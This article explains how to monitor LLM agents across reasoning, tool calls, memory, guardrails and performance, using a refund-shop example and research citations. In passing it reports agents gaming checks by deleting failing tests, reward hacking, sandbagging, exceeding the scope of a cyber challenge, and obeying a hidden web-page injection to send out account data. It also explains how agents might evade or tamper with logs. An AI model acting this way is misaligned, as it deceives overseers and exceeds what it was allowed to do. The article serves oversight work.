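# Monitoring LLM agents in layers: reasoning, tool calls, memory, guardrails and performance

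## What an agent does and what can be recorded about it

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and can call outside software, known as tools, and act on the results. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a database, edit a file or pay a bill. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and research. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

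Agents also fail in ways that ordinary software mostly does not. Given the same task, the model can take a different path on each run (one execution of the agent, from the task to the final answer or stop), and it can take a wrong path without any program reporting an error. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to move a patient's medical appointment and must keep the old slot until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no other, yet every tool call returns a success code. To catch this fault, someone has to know more about the run than whether the software worked.

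### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in its agent toolkit documentation as a cycle: receive a prompt, respond or request tools, run the tools, and repeat. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the same cycle to explain a coding agent, and OpenAI considers it central to every AI agent.

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an LLM agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her espresso machine arrived broken and asks for her money back.

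1. The shop's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model reasons. It writes text about what to do next, its chain of thought, and then either answers or requests a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as "look up order 3318". The model cannot execute it.
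3. Outside software executes the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The model receives the longer context and reasons again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, or until the software stops the run.

In this run, the agent goes through its loop four times. It fetches a stored note about the customer, looks up the order, pays 480 dollars to her card and tells her the money is on its way.

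Agents store notes because their context does not outlast the run. Some of it can be lost even during a run, since many agent frameworks drop the oldest text when the context fills up, and early instructions can disappear with it, as Wang, Pei and colleagues point out. Designers therefore give agents a store outside the model, typically a database that the agent can search. A memory write saves something there that a later step or run can read. Some agents also start other agents to do part of the work, so the record of a single task can branch into a tree, as *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes.

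### Five layers of records

A company could keep almost no record of what an agent does. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts a shallow log, which may hold only the final answer or a pass/fail result, with "deep telemetry", which also includes the retrieved context, the arguments of each tool call, permission requests, costs, rejected alternatives and human interventions. Software that keeps the fuller record usually organizes it as a trace, which links the records of the timed steps in one run. Each step's record is called a span. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to find faults in such traces, each span has an identifier, a kind, a status, a start time, a duration and usually an input and output. A typical run in the study produced between a few tens and a few hundred spans, and one representative run of a database assistant produced 64.

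It helps to sort the records about an agent by what they describe. Each kind of record is a layer, and five layers cover most of what people argue over. The table assumes the common arrangement in which a company rents a model from a provider and builds its own agent around it.

| Layer | What it records | Question it answers | Model provider sees | Company running the agent sees | User sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
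| Chain of thought | The text the model writes while reasoning | Why did the agent take this step? | The full text | A summary or nothing | What the product displays |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, status, time | What did the agent do? | Requests, and results that return to the model | Everything it chooses to log | Detailed traces in some products |
| Memory | What the agent stored or read, when, and from what source | What did the agent bring from earlier? | Notes that enter the context | The whole store | Notes, if the product displays them |
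| Guardrail decisions | The rule or classifier, what it checked, its verdict | What did a safety check allow, block or escalate? | Decisions of its own guardrails | Decisions of the guardrails it runs | A refusal or a request for approval |
| Performance | Time, tokens, cost, errors, task success | Does the agent work, and at what price? | Time and tokens of model calls | All of it, over many runs | The wait, perhaps a usage notice |

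In the table, a guardrail is a rule or classifier that can allow, block or escalate an input, an action or an output. A trigger is any event in which a guardrail blocks or escalates something. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for.

Access to the reasoning in the first row varies the most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the company also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary to developers who opt in. OpenAI does report how many tokens the reasoning took, so a developer can tell that the model reasoned at length without seeing what it wrote. A company that runs a model on its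 own machines can access the full text directly. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle that text for one such family of models.

Users see even less, and how much they see depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Staufer and colleagues note that when a business assembles an agent on someone else's platform, the platform's provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

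### One refund in five records

Suppose the shop runs its own model and keeps all five layers. The espresso machine then leaves these records.

| Layer | Record of the refund run |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The machine arrived broken, six days ago. The note records a manager's approval up to 500 dollars, so I can pay." |
| Tool calls | Order look-up, order 3318: espresso machine, 480 dollars, delivered six days ago; success. Payment: 480 dollars to the customer's card; success. |
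| Memory | Read of note 58: "Manager approved refunds up to 500 dollars for this customer." Written three weeks ago by an earlier run; source: an email from the customer. |
| Guardrail decisions | Payment rule (a person reviews any refund above 500 dollars): amount 480 dollars; allow. |
| Performance | 11 seconds, four model calls, 6,200 tokens, 4 cents, no errors, task complete. |

The trace of this run has nine spans: one for the whole run, four for model calls, two for tool calls, one for the memory read and one for the guardrail's decision.

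The refund is still wrong, because the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above 200 dollars and no manager approved this one. Three weeks earlier, in an email about another order, the customer had claimed that a manager had agreed to refunds of up to 500 dollars. The agent that handled the email stored her claim as a fact.

Four of the five records look normal. The reasoning follows from the note and appears consistent with the shop's policy. The tool calls show that the order exists, the price matches and the payment went through. The guardrail checks amounts, and 480 is below the limit of 500. The run time of 11 seconds and the cost of 4 cents are also normal. Only the memory record reveals the fault, because it shows that the approval came from the person who wanted the money.

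Even that depends on how the shop keeps its memory records. If it had saved the text of note 58 without the source, all five layers would have looked healthy. An investigator could in principle find the email in the trace of the earlier run, but nothing in the refund's records would point her to that trace among thousands. The record of where a piece of information came from and what it later influenced is called its provenance.

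### Logging, monitoring and guarding

People often confuse logging, monitoring and guarding. Logging means keeping a record. Monitoring means reading that record and raising an alert, and the monitor can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Guarding means stopping an action before it takes effect. For example, Anthropic's agent toolkit has "hooks", pieces of code that can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. A monitor that reads the shop's logs every night isn't guarding, because the 480 dollars are already gone by then. Guarding also produces records, so guardrail decisions count as a layer too.

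Logs can come from inside or outside the agent. In the comparison by Wang, Sun and colleagues, most methods build logging into the agent's own software, where the most information about each step is available. A smaller group intercepts traffic at the agent's boundary, for instance at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and few methods do both. Boundary logs can capture activity that the agent's software does not report, but someone has to work out which agent and which step caused it.

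Wang, Pei and colleagues measured the difference between finding a fault late and stopping it early. They built 32 small tasks, including order processing, ran each three times and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, such as updating the wrong order or skipping a policy check. With no intervention, half the runs avoided unsafe operations. When the agent could repair its work after a failed run, 99% of the runs ended with the correct result, but the safe share stayed at 50% because the repair could not undo an unsafe operation such as changing the wrong order. When a monitor followed the run and interrupted the agent at signs of a fault, the safe share rose to 87.5%. In the remaining failures, the agent had done something irreversible before the next check. (The paper uses "monitoring" for collecting records, called logging above, and "anomaly detection" for reading them.)

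The same monitor flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. Its miss rate, the share of bad cases it fails to flag, was 0 out of 72, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, was 0 out of 24. People judge monitors by these two rates. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything also has a miss rate of zero.

The two zeros do not show that the monitor is perfect. If the 24 clean runs were independent, a monitor that raises false alarms on almost 12% of clean runs would still have a one in twenty chance of raising none. Each task ran three times, so the runs were not independent and the uncertainty is larger. The researchers also planted the faults themselves, in workflows they had designed.

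The refund shop gives an example with worse rates. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds a month, of which 10 are improper, and a simple rule flags every refund above 400 dollars. If 6 of the improper refunds exceed 400 dollars, the rule misses the other 4, a miss rate of 40%. If 99 of the 990 proper refunds also exceed it, the false-alarm rate is 10%. Staff then receive 105 alerts, of which 6 are correct.

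### No standard set of layers

The five layers are chosen for convenience, and no standard prescribes them. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) divides the same material into three "surfaces": operational, cognitive and contextual. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, defines 18 event types in five categories of its own. Google Cloud advises its customers to monitor six things: model interactions, tool use, behaviour and reasoning, performance, security and safety, and quality. That list has no separate heading for memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists memory reads and writes alongside model calls, tool calls, decision branches and totals such as errors and latency, but has no separate entry for guardrail decisions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* gives those decisions their own spans, on the grounds that a trace of model and tool calls alone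 is not enough for a diagnosis.

An older scheme, from the operation of ordinary software, divides records into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, logs are entries about single events, and traces connect the steps of one execution. This scheme sorts records by form, whereas the five layers sort them by content, so one layer can contain all three. For example, the shop's payment of 480 dollars can appear as a line in a log, as a span in a trace and as one more refund in the daily count.

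OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for such data, is extending the older scheme to agents. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), its conventions record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and token use and duration as metrics. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development" in spring 2026.

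In practice, companies tend to record operational data. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, but less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Even a long log may therefore not show why an agent did something. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimbursed it, while every span in the trace was marked as successful.

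People who run agents disagree about how much this gap matters. Some put tool calls first because they want evidence that outside software can confirm, and they regard a model's account of its reasons as weaker evidence. Others put the chain of thought first because a bad plan can appear there before any harm, though their case depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from an agent's records whether it is misbehaving. Neither approach would catch the false approval in note 58, since the payment was regular and the reasoning was sound. A guardrail that required the manager's own signature would have stopped the refund without anyone reading a trace. Performance figures would never single out one refund of 480 dollars, but they might well change if a hundred customers learned the same trick. Each further layer takes storage and reading time and exposes more customer data,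 so a company has reason to ask whether one kind of record, kept well, could be enough.

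## The case for recording every tool call

Engineers who put tool calls first focus on the point at which an agent does harm. An agent changes the world when outside software carries out its request, such as by making a payment or deleting a file. The text the model writes before the request has no such effect. An answer can also do harm, for instance by misleading a customer, but the software that delivers it can record it word for word.

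Engineers can also record actions exactly, because each tool call consists of a specific tool, its arguments and a result. Other parties often record the same event, so an auditor can find mistakes by comparing the records. For example, the refund agent's $480 payment appears in the shop's log, the payment company's books and the customer's card statement. An auditor can't check the model's chain of thought this way, because nobody has a second record of the model's reasons.

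A team that runs agents in production makes a similar case on the blog of the CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry. Its agents repeat themselves, waste tokens and produce plausible but slightly wrong output, and they rarely crash with an error message. Among other things, the team wants to use its records to check whether an agent did what it claimed, so it needs a record of the agent's actions besides the agent's own account.

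An exact record also helps to find the step that went wrong. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of this step from earlier research on agent failures. A run is written as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where s₀ is the starting state of the system and each later s is the state after the action a before it. f(σ) is 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails, and g(σ, i) is the same run with action i corrected. Step i is faulty if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. In the medical appointment case, the patient would still have her slot if the agent had searched before cancelling, so the cancellation is the faulty step.

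Some tools run this test. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe DoVer, which changes a suspected message or plan and reruns the rest to see whether the outcome changes. SymTrace replays a run up to the point of the change and keeps everything before it fixed. Both need a faithful record of the earlier steps. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that the definition has a gap, because a run can count as completed even if the model made something up in its reasoning and answered incorrectly. The definition also depends on someone knowing that the run failed, but the shop's software counted the 480-dollar refund as a success.

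### From web search to agents

The method for recording such steps is older than LLM agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google used to follow requests through its data centres. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. When a search was slow, an engineer could measure the delay but often could not tell which service had caused it.

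Dapper gives each traced request an identifier, and the programs that work on the request pass it along. Every unit of work becomes a span, which holds its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. With these identifiers an engineer can rebuild the whole request as a tree. The nine spans of the refund run would look like this, with invented times:

| Span | Parent | Work | Seconds |
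|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Whole refund run | 0.0–11.0 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call, requests the customer's note | 0.0–2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | Read of note 58 | 2.4–2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | Model call, requests the order | 2.5–4.9 |
| 5 | 1 | Order look-up | 4.9–5.2 |
| 6 | 1 | Model call, requests the payment | 5.2–7.9 |
| 7 | 1 | Payment of 480 dollars | 7.9–8.8 |
| 8 | 7 | Check by the payment rule | 7.9–8.0 |
| 9 | 1 | Model call, writes the reply | 8.8–11.0 |

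*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to compare agent frameworks. It describes each recorded operation as showing what the agent did, when it happened and which earlier operation led to it. Here "led to" means only "triggered". The tree shows that the payment triggered the rule check, but it does not record why the model requested the payment.

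Google traced only a sample of its requests. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request to a web search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. Tracing one request in 16 added 2.1%, which was within their measurement error, and they found that tracing one in 1,024 still gave enough data for high-volume services. They reasoned that any notable pattern in such a service will occur thousands of times, so a small sample will contain it.

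That reasoning fails for rare harm. If the refund shop traced one run in 1,024, it would have about a 1% chance of keeping any of the month's 10 improper refunds. Tracing every run is practical for agents because they are slow and comparatively few. Sigelman and colleagues thought that services with dozens of requests per second could bear the overhead of tracing all of them. Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create and close a span, so nine spans would add less than two millionths of a second to an 11-second refund, even on 2010 hardware. Writing spans to disk takes longer, but Dapper did that in the background.

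Agent developers also depart from Dapper by recording the data in each call. For privacy, Dapper stored the names of operations but not the data that passed between programs, unless a developer chose to add some. A trace like that would show that an agent made a payment, but not the amount or the recipient. Anyone who wants to judge an agent's actions needs the arguments and results, and so has to store customer data that Google's engineers preferred to leave out.

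Dapper's spans mostly describe messages between programs. In 2024 Dong, Lu and Zhu proposed AgentOps, a scheme of spans for the things an agent does. As AlSayyad and colleagues describe it, AgentOps arranges spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls in a hierarchy. (Wang, Li and colleagues use the same name for something broader, the whole business of monitoring agents, detecting anomalies, finding their causes and resolving them.)

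The shared identifier matters even more when several agents handle one task. A sample log by Wang, Pei and colleagues records a refund handled by two agents. A planning agent splits the request into a policy check, a payment call and a verification, and then a policy agent takes over. Their first entries are about a third of a second apart. In a busy shop, entries for other refunds would appear between them, and the trace identifier shows which entries belong to the same refund.

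### The OpenTelemetry conventions

An engineer can read such traces with standard software only if different agents use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply these names. The copy from spring 2026 defines the following operations, among others:

| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | None |
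| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent | The whole run |
| `chat` | One call to a chat model | Four spans |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Order look-up and payment |
| `retrieval` | A search in a store of information | Perhaps the read of note 58 |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a model call as one that generates a response or requests a tool call, which matches the two ways a turn of the agent loop can end. A later version of OpenTelemetry's agent conventions adds a span for invoking a workflow. The list of operations from spring 2026 has none for a memory write or a guardrail decision, so a team that wanted to record those would have had to create its own names for them.

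OpenTelemetry sets a requirement level for each field of a span. When an agent is invoked, it requires only the operation and the model's provider. It also requires the agent's name, the conversation ID and the type of any error under certain conditions, such as when the information is available. It recommends recording token counts and the name of the model that answered. The system instructions and messages, which contain most of what an investigator would want to read, are opt-in.

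OpenTelemetry's field list for tool calls includes an identifier, the arguments and the result. For the refund, these fields would hold the order number, the $480 amount and the payment confirmation. A shop should check that its software fills them in, since recording tools often leave content out by default. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of Python can turn on recording for calls to OpenAI's models, but the developer has to enable the capture of prompts and answers separately.

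OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. They now have their own repository, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI models, dates the move to June 2026. In August, it described the new repository as in development and without an official release. OpenTelemetry advises existing recording tools to keep the older names by default and offer the newer ones as an option, so two products can both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same field.

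### How AgentTrace records a run

AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, is a package that lets a developer collect such spans from a Python agent without rewriting the agent. Suppose the refund agent has a function called `pay_refund`.

1. When the agent starts, AgentTrace replaces `pay_refund` with a wrapper, a function of the same form that contains the original. It can do this for all the agent's public functions or only for a chosen list.
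2. The agent calls `pay_refund` as usual. The wrapper gives the call a span identifier and attaches it to the run's trace identifier. It writes a start event with the function's name, a summary of the arguments and the time.
3. The wrapper runs the original function, which pays the 480 dollars.
4. If the result contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper removes the passage and stores it as an event of its own.
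5. The wrapper writes a complete event with the duration and a summary of the result, and hands the result back to the agent. If the function fails, it writes an error event and passes the error on, so that the agent behaves as it would have done without the wrapper.

AlSayyad and colleagues call these start, complete and error events the operational surface. The cognitive surface holds prompts, answers and whatever reasoning the model provider returns. The contextual surface holds exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. AgentTrace records these exchanges by modifying, while the program runs, the common Python libraries that handle them. It labels every event with its surface, the time, and trace and span identifiers. It saves operational and cognitive events to a local file and can also export them to OpenTelemetry. Contextual events go mainly to OpenTelemetry.

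Start events help staff find calls that were interrupted. If the shop's server loses power during a payment, the log contains a start event with no matching end event, so staff know which payment to check. A log of only finished calls would have no entry for that payment.

AlSayyad and colleagues claim that AgentTrace has low overhead. A successful call typically produces two events, which AgentTrace exports in batches in the background. The claim is plausible, since a model call takes seconds, but the paper reports no measurements of delay or storage and no test of how many events AgentTrace captures or loses.

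Lost records could matter more than delay. AgentTrace is designed so that its own failures never stop the agent. The CNCF post recommends the same for traces and accepts that the team will lose records when the tracing service is down. This suits debugging, where one missing trace hardly matters. An auditor needs a stricter rule for payments, such as requiring a start event to reach storage before the money moves. The agent then has to wait whenever the log is unavailable, so a shop might reserve the rule for calls it can't undo.

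### Inside the agent or at its boundary

A wrapper records only what passes through it. Suppose a coding agent uses its shell tool to start a script. The script downloads and runs a program that deletes a folder. AgentTrace would record only one successful call to the shell tool. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider this the main weakness of recording inside the agent's software, because an agent can escape it with a single shell command. They also object that developers have to keep updating such recorders as agent frameworks change.

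The alternative is to record at a boundary the agent has to cross. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Wang, Li and colleagues explain that in MCP, a client on the agent's side sends a structured call to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A gateway between the client and server can copy both messages. Other recorders watch the network or the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program.

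| Position of the recorder | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Calls, arguments, results, notes, any reasoning text | Programs that the agent's commands start |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through, with its result | Commands that run on the agent's own machine |
| Network | Which machines the agent contacted, and when | The content, when the traffic is encrypted |
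| Kernel | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose, and events on other machines |

AgentSight combines the kernel's record with the model's text. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can copy the agent's exchange with the model as plain text. Another follows the agent's process and all its descendants and records the programs they start, the files they open and the connections they make. In the script example, AgentSight could record the deletion as well as the shell call if its operator had set it to watch for deletions.

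AgentSight then infers which text led to which action from the ancestry of each process, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, and matches between the response and the action, such as the same file name in both. A second language model checks the joined trace for suspicious behavior. Zheng and colleagues write that these signals "definitively establish" the causal links. That seems too strong, because an agent can start two commands within half a second and mention the same file in both. Sigelman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that inferring which messages belong together makes a system easier to install than tagging every message does, but the system then needs more data to be accurate.

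The measured overhead is small. Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

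The paper's claim of "less than 3%" refers to the mean, which is 2.9%. Three runs are few when the model's response time varies from run to run, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how much the times varied. The 1.1 seconds on the coding task could be partly due to chance. The table also leaves out the overhead of the second model, which runs separately from the agent.

In one test of AgentSight, researchers asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed, sending a system file that listed the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model rated the trace as a likely attack because the actions did not fit the task. An in-app log might have shown only a successful build command. The test included one planted attack and no harmless runs, so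 it can't show how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms.

Boundary records can't replace internal ones. AgentSight would record the refund agent's connection to the payment company but not what happened on that company's machines. It also can capture only the reasoning that the model provider returns, which may be a summary or nothing at all. Wang, Sun and colleagues name only two systems that combine internal context with outside observation, and they regard the combination as unfinished work.

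### Logs that resist tampering

A record of actions is good evidence only if nobody has changed it. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit its own log, and so may an employee who made a mistake. The usual first defence is an append-only log, where programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. The CNCF team keeps one for every tool call, memory operation and "governance decision", and removes passwords and personal data before writing each entry.

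AgentTrace also writes its files in append-only form, but this doesn't stop other programs from changing them, including the agent if it has permission to edit them. Keeping the log on another machine that accepts only new entries from the agent is safer. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues call the kernel boundary tamper-proof, but an agent with administrator rights on the machine could switch off AgentSight's recorder.

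A hash chain makes changes detectable even when it can't prevent them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the new fingerprint. In a toy version, the initial fingerprint is zero, and each new one is the last two digits of the refund amount plus 7 times the previous fingerprint. Suppose someone changes the first refund from 480 dollars to 48.

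| Entry | Original amount | Fingerprint | Altered amount | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 35 | 95 | 35 | 71 |
| 3 | 210 | 75 | 210 | 07 |

The change to the first entry alters every later fingerprint. An auditor who wrote down the last one, 75, can recalculate the chain and will get 07. She doesn't need a copy of the log, only the final fingerprint. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since many amounts share their last two digits. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256.)

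The auditor has to keep her fingerprint where the forger can't reach it, because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate everything after it. The fingerprint also has to be recent, since one from Monday doesn't protect Tuesday's entries. Even then, the hash chain will be consistent if the agent's software never recorded a payment or recorded the wrong amount from the start. The shop can look for these errors by comparing its log with the payment company's statement, which is easier for tool calls than for any record that stays inside the agent.

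### What logging systems leave out

A complete, unaltered log can still lack information that someone needs. The survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, dated November 2026, is the broadest comparison of what agent logs contain. They narrowed 117 candidate papers to 90 studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, on how to produce, organize and analyse such logs. They compared the 16 studies of logging itself on ten criteria.

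| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where does the system record? | Whole runs; single model or tool calls; communication between agents or components |
| What does it record? | Context of the run; inputs and results; times and costs; reasoning; permissions |
| How does it record? | Inside the agent's software; at a boundary |

Most systems record individual calls and link them to a run. Fewer record what passes between agents. A log may show that a planning agent finished and a payment agent started, but not what authority the planning agent gave the payment agent. Few systems record reasoning or permissions. Wang, Sun and colleagues discuss two that record reasoning, including AgentTrace, and three that record permissions.

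The survey attributes the gap to the effort involved. Software can observe inputs, results and times as the agent runs, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. If a log lacks the reasoning, a later tool can only guess at it. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The survey covers only 16 research systems, so the finding may not hold for the products that companies buy.

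### A permitted call for a bad reason

The missing reasons matter most when the action breaks no rule. Suppose two customers of the shop each ask for a 150-dollar refund on a scratched coffee grinder and attach a photo. The shop refunds damaged goods, and a manager must approve refunds only if they are 200 dollars or more. In the first run the agent writes, "The photo shows the scratch, so the policy covers this." In the second it writes, "I see no scratch, but she will give me a bad rating if I refuse. I'll pay."

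Both runs look up an order and successfully make a payment of 150 dollars, so their tool calls differ only in the order numbers. A recorder at the gateway or in the kernel would add no information that distinguishes the runs. A monitor that reads only actions therefore has to pass both or flag both.

Engineers reasonably reply that if the reason for a payment matters, the shop can record it in a form that outside software can check. The payment tool could require a damage report, and a second program or an employee could compare the report with the photo. For larger refunds, the tool could require a manager's approval number and look it up in the manager's own system. The log would then hold the approval along with the payment, and the false approval in note 58 would have had no matching number. A limit on each payment also caps the loss from any single bad reason, and an agent that often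 pays to avoid bad ratings leaves a pattern across many refunds.

They also argue that the second agent could have paid for the same bad reason but written the first agent's sentence. Its chain of thought would then have looked fine, even though the photo still showed no scratch. On this view, checking the facts behind an action is worth more than reading the agent's explanation of it.

The reply is convincing for refunds, where the shop knows in advance which facts make a payment proper, but weaker for an agent with broad permissions. A coding agent may delete a test because it is out of date, or because it fails and the agent is trying to get its own work to pass. Both deletions are permitted, and there is no approval number to check. A reviewer could work out from the code whether the test was still needed, but she would first have to find that deletion among hundreds of ordinary changes.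 She could find it from a sentence in the chain of thought such as "this test keeps failing, so I'll remove it".

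## The case for reading the agent's chain of thought

The model writes its reasoning before it requests a tool call, so a monitor that reads "this test keeps failing, so I'll remove it" can act before the agent deletes the test.

People who favor monitoring the chain of thought first say that an agent's intent often appears there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that because today's models reason in natural language, people can monitor that reasoning for an intent to misbehave. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose researchers rarely sign the same document.

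OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, the agent attacked targets outside the scope of the challenge. The institute also looked at a subset of runs that were more likely to go out of scope. In all of them, the agent considered the scope in its chain of thought, and it often went ahead anyway. A log of tool calls would have shown the attacks, but not that the agent had thought about the limits beforehand.

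Reading an agent's reasoning matters most when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed on purpose.

The chain of thought should also be more revealing when a task is difficult, because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. It would therefore have to use the text to work out a harmful plan with many steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rely on earlier experiments to claim that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. They accept that on easy tasks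 the text may be a rationalization with no connection to how the model reached its answer.

According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI already reads chains of thought to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI has claimed that such monitoring would have caught the attack early.

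### From reasoning to an alert

Customers using a Claude or GPT model can monitor at most a summary of its reasoning, which may omit a crucial sentence. OpenAI can read the full text, and it monitors the chains of thought and actions in all of Astra's tool-using traffic, both internal and customer.

Suppose the refund shop runs an open model and wants to catch refunds like the one for the unscratched coffee grinder.

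1. The shop's software collects the customer's message, the agent's chain of thought and, if the shop wants, its tool calls.
2. It sends them to a second model with a question, such as "Did the agent pay for a reason that the refund policy does not allow?"
3. The second model returns a score from 0 to 100. "I see no scratch, but she will give me a bad rating if I refuse" might get 95, and "The photo shows the scratch, so the policy covers this" might get 5.
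4. The software compares the score with a threshold and raises an alert if the score reaches it.

The shop has to choose the threshold. In a month with 1,000 refunds, 10 of them improper, its monitor might produce these invented results:

| Alert from a score of | Improper refunds flagged | Proper refunds flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 10% | 10% |
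| 80 | 7 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 30% | 2% |
| 95 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 60% | 0.2% |

A company can also respond differently to different scores. OpenAI's monitoring system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for problems with the highest priority.

### Monitorability and its neighbours

Four properties of a chain of thought are easy to mix up.

| Property | Question | How a refund run could fail |
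|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the process that produced the action? | The agent cites the scratch but pays to avoid a bad rating |
| Legibility | Can a reader follow the text? | The agent reasons in gibberish that leads to a payment |
| Coverage | Does the text contain all the reasoning needed to reach the result? | The agent writes only "Pay" |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor tell from the records whether the agent misbehaved? | The monitor can't separate proper refunds from improper ones |

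Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that the text has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to be able to interpret it. The text can still omit steps. If an agent doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning isn't fully faithful, but any monitor that can compute 2 × 2 can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring. It also considers complete faithfulness hard or impossible to measure, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

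A fair measure also needs a baseline. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 1% of the shop's refunds are improper, a monitor that reads nothing and approves everything is right 99% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning and is right 99.5% of the time adds only half a percentage point, although it halves the errors.

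### Scoring legibility and coverage

In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a measure that is "pragmatic" because it needs only a prompt and a capable language model. The grading model reads a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. A legibility score of 4 means the text is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the question. A coverage score of 4 means a person with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from the text without adding any non-trivial step. The researchers report scores as percentages of the maximum, so an average of 3.8 becomes 95%.

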